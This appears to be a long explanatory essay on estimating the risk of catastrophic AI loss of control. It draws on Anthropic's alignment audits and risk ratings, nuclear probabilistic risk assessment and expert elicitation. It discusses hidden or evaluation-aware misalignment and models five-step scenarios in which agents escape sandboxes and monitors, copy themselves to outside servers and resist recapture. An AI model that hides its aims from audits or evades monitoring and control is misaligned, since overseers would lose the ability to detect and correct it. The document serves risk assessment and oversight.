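The main test was Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which scores a model's conduct in simulated situations. The audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had widened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents,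 but acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

A test of 2,000 scenarios will probably find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a model misbehaved in only one situation in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 situations would have an 82 per cent chance of missing the fault. If a developer's agents completed a million runs a year, the fault would occur about 100 times. Auditors can do better than random sampling by choosing situations where they expect the model to misbehave, but only if they predict those situations correctly.

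For the overall rating, the system card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a model labelled only "Model 2". Its argument consists of eight claims. "Pervasive" misalignment presumably appears across most of a model's activity, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular circumstances.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
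|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
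| The analysis of threats | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

Tests are most directly relevant to the claims about covert capabilities and unknown misalignment. The claims about mitigation depend on safeguards such as monitoring, sealed test environments and the security of model weights. A "low" rating therefore applies to a model as a particular company runs it, and another company running the same model with weaker monitoring could not copy the rating into its own register.

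Anthropic gives four arguments that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. It judges that each argument on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they do not share a weakness. They might share one, because a model that could hide its aims from the alignment assessment could have hidden them in earlier generations too. Anthropic lists some of the same worries among its limitations, including that models may be more aware of being evaluated than it believes, have stronger covert capabilities, or change suddenly as they grow.

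### What the word measures

Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. The card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a "very low" rating for the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5.

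So the company changed its rating because of incidents, and did not change it back three weeks later, when it had its best audit scores to date. This makes sense if "low" expresses a degree of belief that includes the company's own uncertainty, because greater uncertainty can then raise the estimate. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the yearly probability is 1 in 100, and a 99 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100,000. If a surprising incident raises that 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the average probability rises about ninefold, from about 1 in 9,100 to about 1 in 990.

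These numbers are invented, and a reader cannot work out Anthropic's numbers from the word "low". People attach very different odds to such words. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had all agreed on, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. An assessor who needs a probability for "low" has to ask the people who chose the word or make a separate estimate.

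Outside reviews provide less independent support than they might seem to. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before release and tested it on five tasks, but it looked at the model's effect on AI research and did not assess alignment. METR staff reviewed the misalignment argument in October, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. The review is useful criticism of the argument, but it relied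 on the company's own account and added no new test of the model.

By November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the model's misalignment risk was still low. He thinks Anthropic's process usually leads to good decisions, but describes it as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He also asks what higher score would have crossed the company's threshold for biological risk. The same question applies to misalignment, because a rating is hard to check if nobody has stated which results would change it.

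### What the developer can enter

A reassuring test result can rule out a path to harm for a limited time. METR, for example, had judged that further incremental development of models like OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a risk through automated AI research or rogue replication, in which a system copies itself and operates outside human control. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR checked whether that judgement still applied. It found a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture, training incentives or access. Seven months later, Sol's horizon was about four times as long, even under the strictest scoring. Such judgements may need renewing every few months.

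The hypothetical developer can record its own results in the same way. The outcomes below are invented alternatives.

| Test outcome | What the developer can enter | What it cannot enter |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail at the simplest replication tasks, with good tools and no refusals | Self-copying is very unlikely for this model until its tools, permissions or training change | "No risk of escape", since an agent might get out another way |
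| Agents complete every step separately | The developer can no longer rule out self-copying on grounds of ability | A probability of escape equal to the average score |
| No escape attempts in 600 propensity runs | An upper limit of 0.5 per cent per run, in test conditions | A rate of zero in customers' runs |
| Escape attempts in 12 of 600 runs | About 2 per cent per run, in test conditions | A 2 per cent chance of catastrophe |

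Each entry should name the version tested, the tools it had, whether its safeguards were on, and how often its outputs mentioned being in a test. The developer should also set an expiry date, and retest before then if it gives the agents a new permission.

The upper limit of 0.5 per cent comes from the rule of three. At a million runs a year, that limit would still be consistent with up to 5,000 attempts. For an agent that can already copy itself, propensity tests alone are unlikely to bring that maximum close to zero.

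A bad test result justifies stronger safeguards well before anyone can say how likely a catastrophe is. If agents copied themselves to an outside server in a test, the developer would know that one step of its scenario was feasible. It would still not know how often agents would attempt this during ordinary work, how often staff would stop them, or how often an agent that survived outside would cause $10 trillion of harm. The result should raise the developer's estimate of the risk, but how much depends on those other steps.

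## Modelling how the harm could come about

A test or an incident record usually covers one step towards a disaster, such as whether an agent can copy itself or how quickly staff can shut it down. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from this evidence, an assessor needs a risk model, which lays out a path from hazard to harm and gives each step a probability. Nuclear engineers developed this method in the 1970s to estimate the frequency of a kind of accident that had never happened.

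### A meltdown estimated from its parts

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage if the plant lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A sceptic can examine very little in an estimate based on a poll like this.

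In the 1970s the Commission tried calculation instead. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and Commission staff member Saul Levine directed a three-year project that combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause the larger one, and an OR gate joins failures that can each cause it alone.

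Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps that share a power supply. Each pump fails once in 100 demands, and the power supply fails once in 10,000. Emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or the power fails:

P(cooling fails) ≈ (1/100 × 1/100) + 1/10,000 = 1/5,000

If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the event tree gives a break without emergency cooling about once in 5 million years. Analysts can estimate this rate without waiting for such an accident, because pumps, pipes and power supplies fail often enough to have their own incident histories. The calculation also shows that the power supply causes half of the risk, although it is 100 times as reliable as either pump.

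The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating reactors in 1975, published the results that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method. According to a summary by the NRC, they could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had greatly understated its error bounds. Lewis agreed with an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right but that there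 was no way to measure whether they were.

Error bounds matter a great deal here. If 1 in 20,000 could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the true figure lies between 1 in 60,000 and about 1 in 7,000. If it could be wrong by a factor of 30, the range runs from 1 in 600,000 to about 1 in 670. A regulator might accept the lower risk but close plants over the higher one. The reviewers also criticised the study's executive summary, which most readers would have relied on. In its history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC writes that the summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data supported.

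The electricity industry's research institute partly disagreed. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were too optimistic by a factor of less than four, if at all, and were more likely to be pessimistic.

The NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. By then American plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2.5 per cent at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 39 per cent at 1 in 1,000, which makes it about 16 times as likely at the higher rate. The accident is therefore substantial evidence that WASH-1400's estimate was too low, but it is a single event, and only part of the core melted. The 1982 precursor study also suggested a higher rate, with a disputed estimate of severe accidents that was 34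 to 90 times the core-melt rate in WASH-1400.

WASH-1400 did better on how an accident would happen. Regulators had worried mainly about a large pipe suddenly rupturing, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks were a more likely cause of a core melt and that human error contributed much of the risk. Both played a part at Three Mile Island. A plant manager would have learned more from the study's accident sequences than from its estimate of 1 in 20,000.

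### Why an AI agent has no pumps

This method is weak for AI because it needs parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can do the same with a neural network. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

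An agent may also find a route that isn't on the diagram. One pump fails independently of another, but an agent that encounters one safeguard can look for a weaker one. A safeguard's failure rate therefore depends on what else the agent could try.

For these reasons, AI risk models mostly break the path to harm into steps, rather than breaking the AI system into parts. An assessor may not know how often a part of a neural network fails, but can still ask how likely an agent is to obtain a server if it tries. Some of these steps happen outside the AI system, in banks or hospitals, whose defences people understand better.

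### Scenario models of misuse

The research organisation SaferAI has published the most detailed method of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps, which the team developed by modelling cyberattacks.

They first choose a small set of scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities, from which they drop the implausible ones and favour attacks with a track record or a clear use for AI. Next, they divide each scenario into factors that can be estimated: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. They then estimate what each factor would be without AI, using past incidents where possible.

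The remaining steps add the effect of AI. The modellers choose indicators, usually benchmarks, and ask experts how probable a stage would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest the AI model could do. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values for all the factors from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage for each draw. The resulting distribution gives the probability that yearly damage exceeds, say, $1 billion.

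A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups using this attack | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of getting into the network | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability of spreading through it unnoticed | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability of causing damage | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
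| Expected damage per year | $120 million | $324 million |

AI makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed and raises the number of attempts by a factor of 1.8. A test of hacking skill alone would have missed the increase in attempts, which is the larger effect.

In a small check of their process, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one reviewer's ability to spot altered numbers does not show that the unaltered ones are accurate.

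SaferAI applied the method to a range of cyberattacks in the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Cybersecurity suits the method unusually well because analysts can take the stages of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and can base many of the starting values on years of recorded attacks.

### Networks that share causes

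A chain of separate probabilities can go badly wrong when the steps have a common cause. Suppose an assessor thinks an agent has a 10 per cent chance of getting past its sandbox and a 10 per cent chance of getting past its monitor. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent. But suppose both depend on whether the agent is unusually good at finding software flaws, which the assessor thinks is 10 per cent likely. An agent with this skill passes each safeguard 55 per cent of the time, and one without it passes 5 per cent of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time on average, but the chance that both fail is now

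(0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55) + (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 3.25 per cent

A Bayesian network makes this kind of dependence explicit. The agent's skill is a node with arrows to both safeguards, and each node has a table of probabilities. New evidence about one node can change the probabilities at others. If the agent gets past the sandbox, the probability that it has the skill rises from 10 to 55 per cent, and the probability that it will get past the monitor rises from 10 to 32.5 per cent.

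*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds. Its case study is phishing, in which attackers trick people with fraudulent messages. The aim is to replace a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" with a probability that can trigger an audit or a pause. The network can include defences as well as attacks, so a model that helps criminals write convincing emails might not cross the threshold if filters also improve.

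In these networks, a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities unless the modeller simplifies it. Standard networks also have no loops, so they cannot directly show defenders reacting to an attack and the attacker reacting in turn.

### Bands in place of points

The method of Wisakanto and colleagues is broader and less precise. Assessors first consider what hazards each of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and forms of access could create, whether it works well or badly. They then trace pathways forward from the system to society and backward from possible harms to the system. For each pathway, they choose a band of likelihood and a band of severity, each typically an order of magnitude wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook collects these estimates into a report card.

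A band such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000" avoids claiming more than the assessor knows, and two assessors can agree on it without agreeing on a number. Murray and colleagues quote the formula that the method suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

For loss of control, the middle factor has to become the agent's own propensity to use the capability, because the harm can occur without anyone misusing the agent.

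### From misuse to loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method would also work for loss of control, because loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. They note that their comparison with a world without AI does not carry over directly, since AI agents cannot escape in a world that has none. The developer would have to estimate the whole risk instead of the increase caused by AI.

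Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that every stage of quantitative modelling fails for loss of control, because there is no established way to divide it into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and no test of AI propensities is good enough to supply the inputs. They also reject fault trees and event trees, which trace harm to failing parts and a clear triggering event. People might instead lose control through many small changes, none of which anyone would call a failure.

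Their objection is strongest for gradual loss of control. If a company slowly gives its agents more permissions while reviewers get used to approving whatever the agents propose, there is no single event from which to start an event tree. An agent copying itself to an outside server is a discrete event, so an assessor can list what would have to happen before and after it. This can be done without past catastrophes, since WASH-1400 had none to draw on. But the developer lacks the data on individual parts that Rasmussen's team had.

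Carlucci and colleagues use methods that look for weak controls without assigning probabilities. In one of them, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, the analyst lists who controls what and works out how each control could be unsafe, for instance by coming too late. A monitor that raises a correct alarm after 30 minutes does not help if the agent needed only five to cause the harm. They applied the methods to a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. The documents named somebody who could widen an AI model's use before an audit but nobody with matching authority to narrow it, though a real company may have such a person and not say so.

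*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also maps pathways without probabilities, and it treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. That division makes sense for the developer too, because its entry concerns escape, and a chain of steps built for escape would reveal very little about gradual loss.

| Method | Use for misuse | Use for loss of control |
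|---|---|---|
| Scenario models (Murray and colleagues) | Tested in depth on cyberattacks | Proposed but untested |
| Bayesian networks for thresholds (Jackson and colleagues) | Phishing case study | Outside the case study |
| Adapted probabilistic risk assessment (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Within its scope, in bands | Within its scope, in bands |
| Pathway maps (Chin) | Weapons and cyberattacks, without probabilities | Sudden and gradual loss, without probabilities |
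| Systems analysis (Carlucci and colleagues) | Not its main purpose | Coding agents inside a developer, without probabilities |

### Five steps from attempt to catastrophe

The hypothetical developer can now build a small model of its own. The probabilities are invented, but a real developer would get most of them from experts. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

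| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| During the year, an agent makes a determined attempt to leave the developer's systems | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It gets out and obtains outside computers to run on | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Nobody can regain control except at extreme cost, if at all | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| The escaped agents gain access to systems through which they could do enormous damage | 0.3 | 0.0018 |
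| The harm reaches $10 trillion before the year ends | 0.2 | 0.00036 |

The result is 0.00036, or about 1 in 2,800. The first three steps give a 0.6 per cent chance of an escape, and the last two give a 6 per cent chance of catastrophic harm after an escape.

None of the five numbers is well known, so the developer should work out how far off their product could be. Suppose each step's estimate has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, and that the errors are lognormal, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The uncertainty of the product then depends on whether the errors are related.

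| Errors in the five estimates | The product is uncertain by a factor of | 90% range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3^√5, or about 12 | 0.00003 to 0.004 | About 0.001 |
| Fully correlated | 3⁵, or 243 | 0.0000015 to 0.09 | About 0.018 |

Independent errors partly cancel, because estimates that are too high at some steps tend to offset estimates that are too low at others. Correlated errors all push the result in the same direction, and the range then runs from less than 1 in 600,000 to almost 1 in 11.

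The last column matters because the developer should enter the average, as with an uncertain frequency, and the high values dominate the average. With each step's probability capped at 1, the average is about three times the product of the best guesses if the errors are independent and 50 times if they are fully correlated. An assessor who enters the product of five best guesses is therefore likely to enter too low a number, even if every guess is reasonable.

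The developer's errors are probably somewhere between these extremes. If its tests failed to bring out the agents' full abilities, its estimates for obtaining computers, resisting recapture and breaking into other systems would all be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this problem to outweigh any other parameter once modellers include it. The amount of harm the escaped agents could do depends more on the outside world, so errors in that estimate are less closely related to the others.

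Jackson and colleagues list relations of this kind among the unsolved problems in their workshop paper. Five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related and ten parameters form 45, so modellers soon have more relations to estimate than there are steps in the model. Most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. But modelling the relations explicitly can add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose of including them.

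### Paths that nobody modelled

The five steps describe only one way in which the agents could escape. An employee might give them outside access by mistake, or they might get out through a supplier's system without ever making a determined attempt. For independent paths with probabilities P₁ to Pₖ, the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ)

If there were two more paths as likely as the first, the total would be about 0.0011, or three times as high. Modellers can allow for unknown paths with a "leak" term, which gives the harm some probability even when none of the listed causes occurs. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

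A model that leaves out paths to harm will tend to underestimate the total risk. Many of today's models may therefore give only lower limits, according to the workshop paper, and nobody has an objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Loss of control is harder to model than cyberattacks because it has no shared catalogue of steps like MITRE ATT&CK. Two teams modelling the same escape could choose different steps and have no simple way to compare their results.

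*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to find missing paths. At regular intervals, one group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters would separately estimate the probability and cost of each. Separating the tasks is sensible because people who have just written a vivid story may find it too believable. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government questionnaire asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. However, the method can only add scenarios that somebody imagines.

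Adding detail within a path can cause underestimation too. An expert might put the chance that an agent gets out and obtains computers at 0.2. If that step were split into three, the same expert might give each part 0.5, which multiplies to 0.125. If every step in the model shrank in the same proportion, the final probability would fall by a factor of about ten, although the expert had learned nothing new about the agents. Murray and colleagues say small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests, but warn that each split forces the modeller to specify a route and so miss others. The developer could also estimate the larger step directly and investigate if the two answers differ much.

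### When the whole model is wrong

Even a wide range around 0.00036 assumes that the model is basically right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this assumption can matter more than anything inside the model. The probability of a disaster X has two parts:

P(X) = P(X, if the model is right) × P(model is right) + P(X, if the model is wrong) × P(model is wrong)

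Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a million. The assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is seriously wrong, and that in this case the risk would be 1 per cent. Then

P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

The resulting probability is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the model's own figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of error. Lowering the model's figure from one in a million to one in a billion would make almost no difference to the result.

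Such errors do happen. The designers of the hydrogen bomb used in the 1954 American test Castle Bravo assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the assumption.

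For the developer, a 1 per cent chance of error would raise the estimate only from 0.00036 to about 0.00046. But 1 per cent is a low estimate of the chance of error in an untested model of an event that has never occurred. With a 20 per cent chance of error and the same 1 per cent risk if the model is wrong, the estimate would be about 0.0023, more than six times the product of the five steps.

The correction's weak point is the risk it assigns to the case where the model is wrong. The model can't supply this figure, and the developer has no list of similar models that failed from which to estimate it. A wrong model might also have overstated the danger. If the true risk in that case were zero, a 20 per cent chance of error would lower the estimate from 0.00036 to about 0.00029. But an estimate near zero can rise much further than it can fall. The correction is therefore most useful as a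 check on claims of extreme safety. An assessor who reports a risk of one in a million should be able to explain why the chance of a serious mistake in the model is far below 1 per cent, or why such a mistake would be harmless.

### Checking a model without a catastrophe

People usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a model without outcomes, yet the model's purpose is to help people avoid those outcomes. The workshop did not resolve this problem, but participants suggested some partial checks.

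One approach is to test parts of the risk model. The developer could put agents in a sealed copy of its systems, count how often they escape, and compare the result with its estimate of 0.2. It could also rehearse an escape to see how long staff take to regain control. Such experiments mostly can't test the last two steps, in which escaped agents gain access to important systems and do $10 trillion of harm.

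Another check is to vary the inputs. In a simple product, doubling any probability doubles the result, so every step matters equally in that sense, but some steps can be more uncertain than others. Suppose the chance that nobody can regain control is uncertain by a factor of 10, and the other four steps by a factor of 3, with independent errors. The product is then uncertain by a factor of about 24. Removing all the uncertainty from one of the other four steps would reduce this to about 20, while narrowing the most uncertain step to a factor of 3 would reduce it to about 12. The developer should probably pay for rehearsals of regaining control before it pays for more tests of whether agents can rent servers.

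The workshop paper recommends comparing several models, because similar answers from models with different structures deserve more confidence than the answer of one model alone. Similar answers are weaker evidence if all the models use the same test results or experts. Even when models give different estimates of a risk's size, they may still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which is enough for many decisions.

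All of these checks go out of date, as test results do. Workshop participants generally preferred to update a risk model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, rather than only on fixed dates.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Someone could fairly object that 0.00036 is false precision. The developer invented the steps, nobody has measured most of the probabilities, and two significant figures make the product look like a measurement. Workshop participants similarly worried that the detail in elaborate models can suggest an accuracy that the data do not support. The NRC recorded the Lewis group's conclusion that the executive summary of WASH-1400 had lent itself to misuse in public discussion of reactor risks. This strengthens the objection, because people would probably quote a single figure for AI agents without its error bounds just as easily.

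Those who favour numbers reply that verbal ratings depend on the same guesses. An assessor who writes "very unlikely" has also judged whether agents will try to leave and whether staff could stop them, but readers can't see those judgements or challenge them separately. With the five steps written out, a security engineer can object to the 0.2 for getting out without disputing the rest. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and none of the increase appears, somebody has to review the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute. This advantage is smaller for loss of control, because there is no yearly damage to compare with the prediction.

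The reply seems stronger, provided the developer reports the range and uses the number only for decisions that the range can support. One such decision is how to rank the escape against the customer data leak in the developer's register. That ranking depends on whether the probability of the catastrophe is above one in a million, and even the lower end of the correlated range, 1.5 in a million, is above it. The developer can't use the number to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, because both ranges extend far above that figure and the model leaves out paths that would raise the risk further.

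*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer equally strong guarantees, because they don't understand their models' internal workings well enough. They can still adopt fixed rules that don't depend on the estimates, such as requiring a person's approval before any agent gains access to the systems that monitor it.

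## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Most of the numbers in the developer's five-step risk model have to come from judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining these judgements. The assessor writes a question, chooses a panel, collects answers in private, circulates the reasons behind them, lets panellists revise, and combines the final answers. The procedure leaves a record that an outsider can check, but it can't supply knowledge that the panellists lack.

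### A question that somebody could settle

A question is resolvable if a neutral judge could later answer it yes or no. "Will AI escape human control?" isn't resolvable because it doesn't define the event. The developer would have to specify which agents it means, how long they must keep running outside anyone's control to count as escaped, who estimates the harm, and when the twelve months end.

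The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) illustrates how much a question's wording matters. In a survey in May and June 2026, the Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Most people would probably call that a restriction, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

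Precise questions can also be too narrow. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that forecasting tournaments use tightly defined questions, such as whether a country will enter a recession within a year, and that these don't reflect how messy real problems are. For instance, a precise question about escape leaves out gradual loss of control. The developer could add a broader question and ask panellists to explain any large difference between their two answers.

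Evaluators can also ask experts about each step of a risk model separately. Security engineers have some basis for judging whether an agent could obtain outside computers. They have much less basis for judging whether the harm would reach $10 trillion, a question closer to the work of economists and insurers.

Some questions will not resolve for decades. For these, an organiser can ask panellists to predict other panellists' answers. Such predictions can be scored much sooner, but they are easy to misreport. According to readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Institute revised a report after critics found an error of this kind.

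### The choice of panel

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety are the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case an assessor should prefer safety specialists. But it may instead be that worried people seek out the arguments, and then a panel of safety specialists may give probabilities that are too high.

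The choice of experts can determine the result. Suppose half of all specialists would say 10 per cent and the other half 0.1 per cent. The median of a nine-person panel is 10 per cent if five members come from the first half and 0.1 per cent if only four do, so replacing one person can change the result by a factor of 100. The developer should therefore recruit from several fields and report each group's answers as well as the combined result. It makes sense to report the answers of its own staff separately, because they know most about its agents but have an interest in the outcome.

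### Private answers and shared reasons

In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation tried the Delphi technique, in which panellists answer anonymously and then revise their answers, on seven experts. They asked how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360. The experiment showed that Delphi can bring experts' estimates closer together, but because no such attack took place, it could not show whether the estimates had become more accurate.

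Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to compare AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that it reduces disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions and reveals real disagreement. Agreement can also come from conformity. A panellist might lower an estimate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent because of new evidence, such as learning that the developer can freeze its agents' payment accounts, or only because the group's median is 1 per cent. In the second case, the change adds no information, and the panel contains fewer independent opinions than it appears to. An assessor can tell these cases apart only by keeping the first-round answers and the reasons for each change.

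### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to the experts who are better at estimating, which Delphi by itself does not do. It is usually called the classical model. The analyst adds seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives a low value with a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below it, a median, and a high value with a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies above it.

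The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. Over N seed questions, let sᵢ be the share of true answers that fell into bin i and pᵢ the share that should have. Then

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

where χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The table shows two invented experts who answered 20 seed questions.

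| Where the truth fell | Ideal | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the low value and the median | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between the median and the high value | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.83 | 0.00014 |

Expert B was badly overconfident, since half of the true answers lay outside ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of them. Cooke multiplies each expert's calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow, informative ranges. He gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Even without the cutoff, and with B's ranges twice as informative as A's, A would get about 3,000 times B's weight.

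No loss-of-control catastrophe has occurred, so an assessor has to draw seed questions from related subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey in which panellists predicted near-term results on METR's time-horizon test, and a similar question would be suitable. The developer could also ask how many control incidents it will log next quarter, or how long its staff will take to regain control in a rehearsal.

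Such seed questions can expose an expert who is overconfident about AI in general. But someone who predicts time horizons well may have no idea how often an escaped agent would cause $10 trillion of harm. Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance-based weights generally beat equal weights on held-out seed questions. Those questions came from the same studies as the ones used to set the weights, whereas the developer would be applying the weights to an event unlike any of its seed questions. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration for AI risk. That seems right for the early steps of the risk model, where suitable seed questions exist, but much less certain for the last steps.

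### What experts have answered about AI catastrophe

The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-term questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them with others of the same type, and later joined mixed groups and revised again. They could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

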